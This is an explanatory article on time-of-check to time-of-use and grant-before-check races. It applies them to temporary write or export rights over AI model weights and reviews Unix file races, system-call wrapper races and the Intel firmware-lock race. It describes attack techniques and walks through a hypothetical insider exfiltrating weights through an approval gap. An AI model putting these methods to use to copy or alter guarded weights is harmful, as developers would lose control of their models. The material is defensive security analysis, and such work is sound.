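# Time-of-check to time-of-use races in granting temporary write or export rights to AI model weights

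## Temporary rights over model weights and how a check can come too late

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers therefore try to keep the weights of their strongest models in closed stores and to open those stores only for particular jobs. A temporary grant is a right that a system switches on for one such job and should switch off afterwards. If the system switches the right on before the check on the request has finished, someone can use the right in the meantime, and a later refusal does not bring back weights that have already been copied out.

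Researchers have documented timing flaws of this kind in file systems, PC firmware, processors and container software, many of them under the name time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). Developers guard model weights with broadly similar access controls, so the same mistake could appear there, though this is an inference from the older cases. Those cases are a reason to look for the flaw, but they are not evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way.

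### What the store holds and why it has to open

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might infer from the weights. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives as its reason for guarding weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta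 model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

It helps the defender that weights are a file, though a very large one, because a developer can put a file in a vault. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights with the research ideas behind a model, which are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and some of which a person can reveal in a short conversation. The drawback of a file is that an attacker who copies it once has all the weights.

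The weights cannot stay locked away, though, because training and running a model require access to them. RAND's researchers identified five environments in which weights need protection. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists these as training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public interface, and deployment on a customer's premises. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, puts work that needs direct access to the weights inside a weight enclave, an isolated network segment for the systems that do this work. The work includes training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose) and running the model.

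An enclave reduces the number of temporary grants of access to model weights, but some are still needed. A process needs permission to store the new weights when a training or fine-tuning run ends, and copies sometimes have to be moved to other sites. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, enclaves at different sites may not connect directly by network, and any transfer above the outbound bandwidth limit has to go on encrypted physical media, so even this very closed design needs a procedure for letting weights out. Such transfers already happen. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model on its own processors, so a copy of the weights must have been moved there.

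### A bad write and a bad export

A write right lets its holder change stored weights, for example to install a new version. An export right lets its holder send a copy outside the protected system. Either is dangerous if the wrong person has it, but what the developer can do afterwards depends on which right was misused.

A bad write replaces good weights with damaged or doctored ones. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives the example of an attacker who alters the weights of a factory's model to disrupt production without stealing anything. The developer can undo such a write by restoring a clean copy, if one exists and somebody notices before the weights go into use. Restoring the file later doesn't correct the answers the doctored model has already given customers or the code it has already written.

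Restoring a clean copy does not undo an export, because the developer cannot recall the weights from someone else's disk or confirm that the other party has deleted them. The theft may also leave no trace in the store, since copying does not alter the original, and SecurityWeek points out that stolen weights could be in use without anyone knowing. A late check is therefore still of some use after a write, because it can trigger the repair, but after an export it can only identify what was taken.

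### Who decides and who enforces

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes decision points from enforcement points in its guidance on zero trust architecture, an approach to network security in which no request is trusted merely because of where it comes from. A decision point decides whether to allow a request, and an enforcement point allows or blocks the action. For a store of weights, the decision point might be a ticket system with a human reviewer, or a rule of dual authorisation (also called two-party authorisation), which requires two authorised people to approve an action. The enforcement point might be a network gateway or a write-protection setting on a storage system.

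In NIST's model, when the decision point approves a session, it configures the enforcement point to let the session start. When it denies the session, or someone countermands an earlier approval, it signals the enforcement point to shut the connection down. These signals take time, and both kinds of race described below occur in the gap between the decision and its enforcement. If one indivisible step made the decision and carried it out, nobody could act in between. The same gap can exist between two consecutive lines of a program.

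NIST's principles are stricter about granting access before a decision than about relying on an old one. Authorisation must be "strictly enforced before access is allowed". A team that relied on the shutdown signal alone to handle refusals would break that principle, even if its system seemed to have all the right components. But NIST also accepts that a requester may have been evaluated only "sometime recently" and not directly before the session begins, so the facts can change after the check. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practical guide from 2025, follows the same pattern. Access to a resource runs only through the enforcement point, and five steps in a fixed order lead up to a session. Rechecks then follow at intervals the organisation chooses, so a stale approval still works until the next recheck.

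### Two orders of events

Five moments are enough to describe what can go wrong. At *request*, someone asks for the right. At *enable*, the enforcement point switches it on. At *decide*, the decision point finishes its check and answers yes or no. At *use*, someone writes to or exports the weights. At *revoke*, the right stops working, possibly some time after the order to switch it off.

In a hypothetical case, a developer blocks export of its weights by default. When an engineer files a ticket, the system grants export rights immediately, so that an urgent transfer can begin while a reviewer reads the request, and revokes them if the reviewer refuses. An engineer with bad intentions files a ticket at 14:00 and starts copying at once. The reviewer refuses at 14:40 and the system revokes the rights at 14:41, but the copy is already complete. This is a grant-before-check race, in which someone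 can use a right after the system grants it and before a failed check leads the system to revoke it.

Suppose the developer then rebuilds the switch so that it stays shut until the reviewer approves. The engineer files a ticket naming a legitimate data centre, and the reviewer approves it at 14:40. At 14:43 the engineer edits the ticket to name a different machine. The switch opens at 14:45, and at 14:50 the transfer software reads the destination from the ticket and sends the weights there. This is a change-after-check race, in which something changes after it passes a check but before it is used.

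| Moment | Grant-before-check race | Change-after-check race |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Enable | 14:00, on filing | 14:45, after approval |
| Decide | 14:40, refusal | 14:40, approval |
| Change to the ticket | None needed | 14:43 |
| Use | From 14:00 | 14:50 |
| Revoke | 14:41 | After the transfer |

Both reviewers answered correctly. In the grant-before-check column, the answer made no difference because the rights had already been granted. In the other column, after the reviewer answered, the engineer changed what the reviewer had been asked about.

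Only the change-after-check race is TOCTOU in the strict sense. The TOCTOU entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is *CWE-367*. It covers cases where a product checks a resource before using it, and the resource's state changes between the check and the use in a way that invalidates the result. A system that grants rights before checking falls outside this definition because there is no result to invalidate yet.

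The main subject here is the grant-before-check race, which has no settled name. The best-known firmware case involves a lock on the chip that stores PC firmware. The chip became writable first, and a handler then decided whether to make it read-only again. CERT/CC's *Intel BIOS locking mechanism contains race condition that enables write protection bypass* (2015) files that case under MITRE's general heading for race conditions, *CWE-362*, which includes TOCTOU as a subtype. CWE-362 covers any code that needs temporary exclusive access to a shared resource but leaves a timing window in which other code can modify it. TianoCore's *Race Condition*, a guidance page for firmware developers, also separates the two orderings, with one heading for data that an attacker modifies after the check and another for races in unlocking a register.

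The closest match in the catalogue is MITRE's *CWE-1280*, which four Intel engineers submitted in 2020. It describes an access check that takes more than one step, so someone can reach the asset before the check is complete. MITRE files it under incorrect order of behaviour and improper access control, not with TOCTOU. The example is hardware description code for a protected register that only one user may change. One line updates the register if a permission signal is on, and the next line works out whether the signal should be on. The register can therefore change before the check is complete. Swapping the two lines fixes this. MITRE wrote the entry for hardware, but people now apply it to software too. GCVE's *Access Control Check Implemented After Asset is Accessed*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a September 2026 flaw in the development platform GitLab that, under certain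 conditions, let some privileged users silently disable an approval step for deployments.

The two races need different repairs. Finishing the check before the grant removes the grant-before-check race, but it can leave a change-after-check race, as the rebuilt export switch shows. For the second race, MITRE advises locking the resource before the check begins, so that the system uses what the reviewer checked. In the example, the ticket would have to be locked before the reviewer opens it.

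### How long the window lasts

The race window is the period during which an action succeeds even though a completed, current check would have blocked it. When the window starts and ends depends on the order of events.

For a change-after-check race, the attacker has to fit the change between the end of the check and the use:

window = time of use − time of decision

*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) defines the window for container software this way, ending it when the operating system last looks up the file name. The paper puts the median window for one well-known flaw at no more than 28 microseconds. The invented ticket gave the engineer ten minutes. If the right stays on for a longer session, every later action is a new use that relies on the old check, and the exposure continues from the change until somebody repeats the check or revokes the right.

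For a grant-before-check race, the window exists whenever the eventual answer would be no:

window = time of revocation − time of enabling

This interval consists of the wait for the decision and the delay before the revocation takes effect. A faster reviewer shortens only the wait. The delay can be harder to deal with, because a switch that blocks new connections but leaves existing ones running does not stop a copy already in progress.

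How much an attacker gains also depends on the action. A small write may need only an instant, but the time needed to export weights grows in proportion to their size, and RAND put frontier models in the terabytes. If the invented developer's weights take up 2 terabytes and the link carries 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes just under 27 minutes, well within a 41-minute window. An egress cap limits how fast data can leave a protected system. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, an attacker can export about 25 gigabytes in the same window, a little over 1 per cent of the file. The cap helps, but if the system opens the switch again for every new ticket and nobody investigates the pattern, an attacker can export the whole model with 82 refused tickets.

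The cap also shows why narrowing the window between check and use does not remove the risk. MITRE recommends shortening this window where nothing better is possible, but adds that doing so "will not fix the problem". An attacker who can retry needs to win the race only once or, for a large file, enough times to transfer all of it.

MITRE also suggests checking again after the use to verify that the action was proper. This is sensible for writes if there is a clean copy to restore. Naeem and Henry's testing tool is stricter. It still counts a program as vulnerable if the program allows a forbidden use and only then detects it and aborts, because "a later check cannot undo a use the contract forbids". This stricter standard is the right one for exports.

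### Atomic steps and failing closed

An operation is atomic if the system carries it out as one step that nothing else can interrupt or observe half done. If deciding whether to grant a right and enabling it form one atomic step, the right is always either off or properly granted, and an attacker has no state in between to exploit. Programmers easily misjudge which operations are atomic. MITRE gives the example of adding one to a number, which looks like a single step in many programming languages, but the processor carries it out as a read, an addition and a write, and other code can run between them. The ticket system has the same problem on a larger scale. "Open the switch if the request is valid" reads like one action, but the developer built it as a sequence in which filing a request opens the switch, a person reviews the request, and a command closes the switch.

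A system fails closed if the right stays off whenever the check does not finish, whether because the reviewer never answers, the ticket server crashes, or a message goes missing. The data screening in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues works this way, keeping material bound for the protected network in isolation until it passes. A design that grants the right before the check turns it off only if the decision point works and the closing command arrives, so a crash before then leaves the switch open with nobody assigned to shut it. An attacker may not need to be fast if stalling the reviewer or overloading the ticket server keeps the switch open longer. A timer that shuts the switch after an hour limits the damage, but the uncapped copy needed less than half an hour.

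Failing closed stops legitimate work whenever the check is unavailable. In its discussion of dual authorisation, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety or the environment needs an immediate response. Most transfers of weights are not such emergencies, but an engineer with a deadline and an absent reviewer has an obvious motive to ask for a switch that grants access as soon as a request is filed.

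## Unix file-permission races and the first attempts to fix them, 1990s to 2009

The best-documented time-of-check to time-of-use race comes from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux. A program checks whether a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers disputed whether a program could prevent this by repeating the check. They published two defences that did so, and a new attack defeated each one the year after it appeared.

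### Two calls and one file name

Most Unix programs run with the rights of the user who starts them. A setuid program runs with its owner's rights instead, and the owner is often root, the administrator account that can open every file. A printing program, for instance, may need root's rights to add jobs to a protected queue, but it should print only files that its user can read. When such a program opens a file, the operating system checks root's rights rather than the user's, so the check always succeeds.

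Since 1979, Unix has had a system call, access(), for programs that run as root on behalf of another user. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. access() reports whether the person who started the program may read or write the file with a given name. If so, the program calls open() with the same name. According to *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004), this was apparently the intended use of access(), and it has been open to a race from the start. Because open() checks only root's rights, the protection depends on the answer from access() still being true when open() runs.

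The answer can go stale because a file name is only a route to a file. To find /tmp/X, the kernel starts at the top directory, looks up "tmp" there, then looks up "X" inside it, and so reaches the record of the actual file. It repeats this lookup for every call that uses the name. Anyone who can write to a directory on the route can make the name lead somewhere else. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe the resulting attack:

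1. The attacker asks a setuid program to write to /tmp/X, a harmless file that the attacker owns.
2. The program calls access() on /tmp/X. The kernel finds the harmless file and answers yes.
3. The attacker deletes /tmp/X and creates a link with the same name to /etc/passwd, the system's list of user accounts.
4. The program calls open() on /tmp/X. The kernel now finds the account list and opens it for writing, because the program runs as root.
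5. The program writes the attacker's text into the account list.

In 1993, the US computer emergency team CERT warned that several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in the feature that logs a session to a file. MITRE still uses the same pattern as an example in its TOCTOU entry, and notes that access() itself behaves as expected. The flaw arises because both calls take a file name. The second call could have used a file descriptor, which refers to the same file whatever happens to its name.

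Opening the file first and checking afterwards is not a safe fix, because it produces a grant-before-check race. A 1994 post to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, explains one problem. If open() creates the file, the program may create it in a place where the user had no right to, and deleting it later may come after the damage. The program may also not know whether it created the file or found it there. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) mentions a worse case. If a program calls open() with the option to empty the file, the contents are gone before any later check can deny access.

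### What makes a race exploitable

Bishop and Dilger set out two conditions for an attack. The programming condition is that the program makes two calls, the second relies on what the first established, and at least one looks up the file by name. The environmental condition is that an untrusted user can change what the name refers to between the calls. If untrusted users cannot write to any directory on the path, the interval is harmless. The invented export ticket, which the engineer could edit after approval, met both conditions.

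In one of their examples, the password-changing program on two commercial versions of Unix let users choose which password file to update, then looked up that file's directory by name four times. By redirecting a link three times between those lookups, an attacker could make the program read a prepared file from the attacker's directory and install it in a victim's home directory. The installed file let the attacker log in as the victim without a password.

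Bishop and Dilger also built a prototype tool that searched source code for suspicious pairs of calls. It listed 24 possible intervals in the mail program sendmail 8.6.10, and the analysis revealed a previously unreported flaw. The tool could establish only the programming condition, so a person still had to check who could write to the directories on each system. Because it matched text literally, it also could not recognise when two variables held the same file name.

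The flaw remained common despite better tools. W. S. McPhee described the general pattern for an IBM operating system in 1974, but Tsafrir and colleagues counted 450 link-based attacks of this type in the US National Vulnerability Database by September 2007. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) listed 224 pairs of file-system calls that could allow such an attack, the most notorious being access() and open().

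### How often an attacker wins

Dean and Hu measured how hard the race was to win by running an attack program against an unprotected access()/open() pair on four machines. The formula below gives the last two columns of the table from their counts.

| Machine | Successful attacks | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, one 500 MHz processor | 1 in 1,500,000 | about 1 million | about 6.9 million |
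| FreeBSD, one 500 MHz processor | 14 in 1,000,000 | about 50,000 | about 330,000 |
| SunOS, one 40 MHz processor | 1,316 in 1,000,000 | 527 | about 3,500 |
| Solaris, two 300 MHz processors | 117,573 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 37 |

The SunOS machine from the early 1990s was easier to attack than the newer single-processor machines. Dean and Hu's explanation is that a kernel lets one program run for tens of milliseconds before switching to another. A faster processor executes more instructions in that time, so it will usually finish both calls before the attacker's program runs. A second processor removes this protection because the attacker's program can run at the same time as the victim. Wei and Pu made the same point about a flaw in the text editor vi in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*. People had long treated such races as low risk because attacks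 depended on lucky scheduling, but they depend on it less on multiprocessors.

The chance of winning a single race is a poor guide to the risk when the attacker can try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

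Naeem and Henry quote Dean and Hu's success rates as ranging from about 6.7 in ten million to 0.12 per attempt. At the highest rate, an attacker has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding within five tries and a 54 per cent chance within six. At the lowest rate, an even chance takes about 1.03 million tries, or roughly a day, since a million attempts on the Linux machine took about 22 hours. The lowest rate is uncertain because it rests on a single success.

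The same formula shows why testing a program by attacking it can mislead. At the Linux rate, a tester who makes a million attempts has a 51 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and one of Dean and Hu's million-attempt runs ended with none. Naeem and Henry built their test framework, Chronos, because a vulnerable program can look fixed when the attacker loses the race.

If each try has a small probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs about 0.69/p tries for an even chance of success. If narrowing the window a thousandfold reduces p in proportion, the attacker needs a thousand times as many tries. This makes the attack harder, but the overall chance of success still approaches certainty if the attacker can keep trying without penalty. If the system locks the attacker out after ten tries, the overall chance is under 7 in a million at the Linux rate. It is still 72 per cent when p is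 0.12, so a lockout helps only if each try is already unlikely to succeed.

Nobody has published such rates for systems that guard model weights, so applying the formula to them is an inference. But the formula depends on repeated attempts, not on anything specific to files, and the hypothetical ticket system also let attackers retry freely.

### Repeating the check

Dean and Hu wanted a defence that programmers could use on any Unix system without changing the kernel. They first proved that no sequence of the existing calls could prevent the race with certainty. The proof assumes that the program can check a user's rights only by file name, that no single call both checks the rights and opens the file, and that the attacker can win any race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each check and swaps in the forbidden file right after. Every check then applies to the permitted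 file and every other call to the forbidden one, so the program has no inconsistency to detect.

They point out that the argument also applies to other cases where a system cannot check a thing and acquire it in one atomic step. By inference, that would include a procedure that reviews an export request and later looks up what to export. Repeating the review would not help against someone who could change the request before and after each review.

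The defence drops the assumption that the attacker can win every race. After the usual access() and open(), the program makes both calls again for k extra rounds, and each time it verifies that it has opened the same file as before. Every access() must find a permitted file, or the program stops. Every open() must find the same forbidden file, or the comparison fails. The attacker therefore has to switch files in every gap between neighbouring calls. With 2k + 2 calls there are 2k + 1 gaps, and if the races are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

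p^(2k+1)

The program's work grows in proportion to k, while the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially. Dean and Hu proposed k = 7, which means the attacker must win 15 races. At p = 0.1, the chance of that is 1 in 10¹⁵, the figure they give. Their own Solaris rate of nearly 0.118 makes it about ten times higher, which would still have been low enough if the assumption about p had held.

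They saw that an attacker might synchronise with the program and win every race, so they proposed random delays between calls. They tested this on a deliberately weakened version that paused after each call. When the pauses were predictable, the attacker succeeded almost every time, even with moderately large k. When the pauses were random, the attacker on the Linux machine won 99,992 of 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds, 43,479 with one and 550 with five. Extra rounds multiplied the attacker's difficulty as the theory predicted, but only when the attacker had to guess the timing.

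### Slowing the victim down

A year later Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, removed the need to guess. Their attack worked because the attacker chooses the file name and the kernel has to follow the whole path it refers to. They built mazes, long chains of nested directories joined by symbolic links (entries that redirect a lookup to another path). On Linux, one name could send the kernel through about 80,000 directories and more than 300 megabytes of data on disk. If any of those directories was not in memory, the kernel suspended the victim program while it fetched the data, and the attacker's program could run.

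The attacker also needed to know when each call had begun. Unix records when a lookup last passed through a symbolic link, so the attack program watched this timestamp on a link near the entrance of the maze. When it changed, the victim's call was already inside, and the attacker could point the outer name at the next maze without disturbing the lookup. Mazes for access() ended at a permitted file, and mazes for open() ended at the forbidden one. The random delays did not help because the attacker reacted to each call and no longer had to predict its timing.

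The attack succeeded against the recommended k = 7 in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. If the 15 races in each trial were independent, the attacker won each race on FreeBSD about 99.4 per cent of the time. Raising k to 100 cut the successes to 22 on Linux and 83 on Solaris, but the attack succeeded in every trial on FreeBSD. With larger mazes, it succeeded against k = 1,000 in 83 of 100 trials on Linux, although each success required winning 2,001 races in a row. A single trial at this setting took more than five minutes, but that delay would matter little to an attacker seeking access to root's files.

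Borisov and colleagues then tried to repair the defence themselves by making the program choose at random between access() and open() in each round. This also failed, because Linux and FreeBSD change a process's user identity during access() and let other programs see the change. The attacker could therefore tell which call was running and supply the right file. The attack succeeded in 19 to 88 of 100 trials at k = 100, depending on the system. Hu later wrote that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. The formula was still correct, but it offers protection only if the attacker sometimes loses.

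### One component at a time

In 2008, Tsafrir and colleagues kept Dean and Hu's repeated checks but applied them to one component of the path at a time. Dean and Hu's program looked up the full name in every round, so an attacker could use a maze to gain time between one visit to a directory and the next. The 2008 program finishes all the repeated checks on one component and moves into the directory it names before taking the next. If a component is a symbolic link, the program reads where the link points and follows that path in the same way, so the kernel never has to cross a whole maze in one call. A further check in each round should catch a link that an attacker swaps in at the last moment.

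To test the design they gave the attacker an advantage that no real one would have. The defending program announced each step in shared memory just before taking it, and the attacker's program read the announcements. They ran this on five multiprocessor machines, with up to six attackers at once and 2,904 runs per machine. The attacker won a single round at most about 6 per cent of the time. If a round takes time t and the attacker wins it with probability p, the expected time until k wins in a row is roughly

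t / pᵏ

The attacker's best tactic was to slow the defender, which raised p but also raised t, offsetting part of the gain. On the most vulnerable machine, an IBM server, the expected time to a successful attack was a little over a month for k = 7, more than two and a half years for k = 8 and 53 years for k = 9. They recommended k = 9.

Those figures are for files on a local disk. When the files were on a network file system, the expected time for an attack to succeed on one Linux machine was 0.8 years with k = 9 and only 5.8 years with k = 10. These are also averages, so an attacker could succeed much sooner. Tsafrir and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not prove the design robust. They wrote that it depended on attackers being unable to slow the defender consistently when each call handled a name with only one component.

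Cai and colleagues (2009), in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, defeated the 2008 design. An algorithmic complexity attack gives a program inputs that force one of its routines into its slowest behaviour, so it could slow the defender even when names were short. The attack worked on several Unix systems, with one processor or many. It also broke a 2003 defence in which the kernel watched for and suspended programs that interfered with a check and its use. Cai and colleagues argued that any such monitor will protect programs imperfectly unless it has a model of them.

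Both defences failed for the same reason. Their designers had measured how often attackers won under known conditions and multiplied the results, but an attacker later changed those conditions. The 2008 test gave the attacker perfect information but did not cover a new way to slow the victim. Tsafrir and colleagues had themselves sketched a deterministic alternative, in which the program opens each path component and reads the permissions from the opened object. They returned to this approach in *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*.

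### Wrappers that check a different copy

An attacker can change more than file names after a check. Some security products add rules to an operating system by placing a wrapper around its system calls. The wrapper intercepts a call, inspects its arguments (the values the program passed, such as a file name or network address) and either blocks the call or lets the kernel carry it out. Every call has to pass the wrapper first, so this seems a sound arrangement of decision point and enforcement point.

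*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that wrappers are flawed because the wrapper and the kernel separately copy many arguments from memory that the calling program controls. One part of the program makes a call with an acceptable address, the wrapper copies and approves it, another part overwrites the address, and the kernel then copies the new one. Watson used this race against Sysjail, a tool for confining programs, to make a program use a network address that Sysjail should have refused.

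The overwrite is easy with a second processor, but Watson managed it on a machine with only one. The attacker arranges for part of an argument to be on disk when the kernel needs it. While the kernel waits for the disk, the attacker has several million processor cycles to change another part that the wrapper has already checked.

Of the 23 Unix wrappers that came with one research toolkit, 16 had at least one such flaw. The race windows in that toolkit often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine. Systrace, a tool that shipped with two versions of Unix, consulted a separate program before each decision, and its windows exceeded 100,000 cycles. The difference in window length had no measurable effect on the difficulty of an attack, and Watson reports a 100 per cent success rate across the packages. An attacker could find the right moment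 by trying different delays and checking the results. If the wrapper replaced an argument with a safe value, the attacker could watch for the replacement and overwrite it.

Watson also attacked the records that wrappers keep. Sudo, a common tool for running commands with another user's rights, had a prerelease feature that used Systrace to log those commands. Watson changed the command line between logging and execution, so the log showed a command that had not run. By inference, a log of weight exports could be wrong in the same way. A log that recorded the destination on the invented ticket at approval would show the legitimate data centre even though the weights had gone elsewhere.

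## The Intel firmware lock that opened before it checked, 2009 to 2018

Intel's lock for PC firmware made the firmware chip writable before a routine had checked whether to allow it, whereas setuid programs on Unix checked before opening the file. *Attacks on UEFI security, inspired by Darth Venamis's misery and Speed Racer* (Wojtczuk and Kallenberg, 2014), a talk at a hacker conference on 28 December 2014, disclosed that an attacker could write to the chip before the routine withdrew write access. This attack, which they named Speed Racer, is a grant-before-check race for write access.

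### Why the firmware chip cannot stay read-only

Firmware is the first code a PC runs when it powers on. It prepares the hardware and then starts the operating system. On older PCs this code is the BIOS and on newer ones it is UEFI, though many people call both BIOS. The firmware sits on a flash chip on the motherboard, separate from the disk.

An attacker who can write to that chip gains a hold on the machine that is very hard to remove, because code on the chip runs at every start and survives a new operating system or hard drive. Butterworth and Kovah point out in their training course *Advanced Intel x86* that other low-level attacks do not last unless the attacker can also change the flash chip. The firmware also installs the code that runs in System Management Mode (SMM), a highly privileged processor mode that the operating system cannot reach. Kovah and Kallenberg write in *How Many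 Million BIOSes Would you Like to Infect?* (2015) that SMM code can read and change all of a PC's memory, while ordinary security software cannot inspect the memory that SMM uses. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine, because malware that has taken over the operating system remotely can try to write to the chip.

Making the chip permanently read-only would stop this, but PCs need to write to it in normal use. Eclypsium's *Protecting System Firmware Storage* explains that a running PC stores settings on the chip and some PCs also install firmware updates while running. Write access to the chip therefore has to be granted temporarily, as it does for a store of model weights.

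By 2013 most new PCs either required firmware updates to carry the manufacturer's digital signature or offered this as an option, as Kallenberg, Butterworth and colleagues noted in *Defeating Signed BIOS Enforcement*. The signature check is part of the manufacturer's update routine, so an attacker who can write directly to the firmware chip avoids it. A researcher had already found an ASUS machine that checked signatures on updates but left the chip poorly protected.

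The first public attacks on signed firmware succeeded before a protection took effect, without having to win a race. In 2009 Wojtczuk and Alexander Tereshkin exploited a bug in the code that draws a PC's start-up picture, which ran before the firmware had locked the chip. Four years later, Kallenberg and colleagues attacked Dell's update routine. The operating system passed it the new firmware in small unsigned packets, which the routine had to assemble before it could check the signature on the whole. A malformed packet could make the routine overwrite its own memory, giving the attacker control before the signature check began. The bug affected the laptop they tested and 22 other Dell systems.

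### Two control bits and a handler

The lock that Speed Racer defeated is part of the chipset, the group of chips that connects the processor to the rest of the PC. One of the chipset's registers, a small set of electronic switches, has two relevant bits. The first, BIOSWE (BIOS write enable), makes the firmware chip read-only at 0 and writable at 1.

The second is BLE (BIOS lock enable). The firmware turns BLE on at startup, and it stays on until the PC restarts. While BLE is on, any change of BIOSWE from 0 to 1 triggers a system management interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and enter SMM. A routine in SMM, called the handler, checks whether the change was legitimate and sets BIOSWE back to 0 if it wasn't.

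BLE was meant to keep BIOSWE at 0, as its name suggests. *LoJax* (2018), a report by the Slovak security company ESET, explains that BIOSWE instead changes to 1 when software requests it, and the interrupt comes only afterwards. The request itself therefore enables writing. The decision whether to allow it comes later, and the handler then revokes permission by resetting the bit.

This arrangement fails open, meaning that BIOSWE stays at 1 if the PC's manufacturer never wrote a handler or an attacker stops the handler from running. Kallenberg and colleagues observed in 2013 that the register only gives the manufacturer a chance to react once the chip is writable. In 2009, two groups of researchers had found a way to slip false code into SMM through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Kallenberg and colleagues used this method to disable the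 handler on a Dell laptop, and could then set BIOSWE to 1 without it being reset. Newer processors largely prevented the cache attack, but the affected vendors did not plan to patch the older machines.

The same paper correctly states that the chip becomes writable before the handler runs, but does not mention that something could write to the chip in between. Specialists looking for weaknesses in this lock wrote the paper, so engineers at PC manufacturers could easily have missed the race too.

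### One core and then two

On a PC with a single processor core, the lock works despite its order. Suppose malware has taken over the operating system:

1. The malware sets BIOSWE to 1, and the chip becomes writable.
2. The chipset raises the interrupt. The core stops running the malware and enters SMM.
3. The handler finds that the change was not legitimate and sets BIOSWE back to 0.
4. The core leaves SMM and resumes the malware, which tries to write. The chip is read-only again, so the write fails.

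The chip was writable during steps 2 and 3, but the malware could not write to it then because the PC's only core was busy with the check. Granting the write access and checking it were effectively atomic because the PC had a single core, not because of anything in the lock itself.

The malware can keep running on a second core while the first core starts the check. ESET describes an attack with two threads (parts of a program that can run at the same time). One keeps setting BIOSWE to 1 while the other keeps trying to write. The second core also has to enter SMM, but it can complete a write first.

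| Step | First core | Second core | Firmware chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets BIOSWE to 1 | Keeps sending write commands | Becomes writable |
| 2 | Enters SMM | Completes a write before entering SMM | Writable, contents changed |
| 3 | Runs the handler, which resets BIOSWE | Waits in SMM | Read-only again |
| 4 | Leaves SMM and sets BIOSWE to 1 again | Leaves SMM and resumes writing | Writable again |

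The handler produces the correct result at step 3 and acts on it, but it does not undo the write. The attack can work on a single core if that core has hyper-threading, which lets it run two streams of instructions at once. The second processor in Dean and Hu's Solaris machine helped their attacker in much the same way.

Kallenberg and Wojtczuk pointed out that failed attempts carry no penalty. The handler resets the bit and the PC keeps running, so the attacker can set the bit again immediately. According to Eclypsium, the lock may block many writes, but one eventually gets through, and the attacker repeats the process until all of them have. The malware can replace as much of the firmware as it needs, one section at a time.

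The chance of at least one success therefore rises with every try, as it did for the Unix races, but the attacker here also keeps whatever each success gains. If a job takes n separate writes and each try succeeds with probability p, the expected number of tries is

n / p

Unlike Dean and Hu's defence, the Intel lock did not require the attacker to win every race in a row. Each successful write stayed on the chip even if the next try failed, so the expected number of tries grew in proportion to the number of writes needed. In a hypothetical attack needing 1,000 writes, with a 1 per cent chance of success per try, the attacker should expect to make about 100,000 tries.

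CERT/CC gave the flaw a base severity score of 6 out of 10 and rated the attack complexity as high. Wojtczuk and Kallenberg covered it with other flaws in their talk and described them as reliably exploitable. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a single try may well fail, but an attacker with unlimited tries can count on succeeding.

A store of weights could depend on the same kind of accident, though this is an inference from the firmware case. An export switch might open on request while the engineer's session freezes until a reviewer answers. The freeze stops the engineer from using the right early, unless a second session under the same account is already retrying the transfer in the background. The designers may have tested the switch with only one session and concluded that it worked.

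### What the race exposed

Two groups thought of the race independently. Sam Cornwell and John Butterworth at MITRE suspected it, as did Wojtczuk at the security company Bromium, according to *Betting BIOS Bugs Won't Bite Y'er Butt?* (Kovah and Kallenberg, 2015). Kallenberg, then also at MITRE, proved it by building a working attack. CERT/CC credits Kallenberg and Wojtczuk with reporting the flaw (CVE-2014-8273) and Butterworth and Cornwell with discovering it independently.

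An attacker needed an account on the machine and, in the worst case, could plant malicious code in the firmware. They could also damage the firmware so that the PC wouldn't start. Many PCs used the same lock to protect the part of the flash chip that stores settings for Secure Boot, which lets a PC start only software with an approved signature. On those PCs, an attacker who won the race could bypass Secure Boot.

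Kovah and Kallenberg wrote that the discovery raised the share of vulnerable machines in a sample of business PCs from 30 to 80 per cent. The share rose, although the machines had not changed, because their owners could no longer count BLE as a protection.

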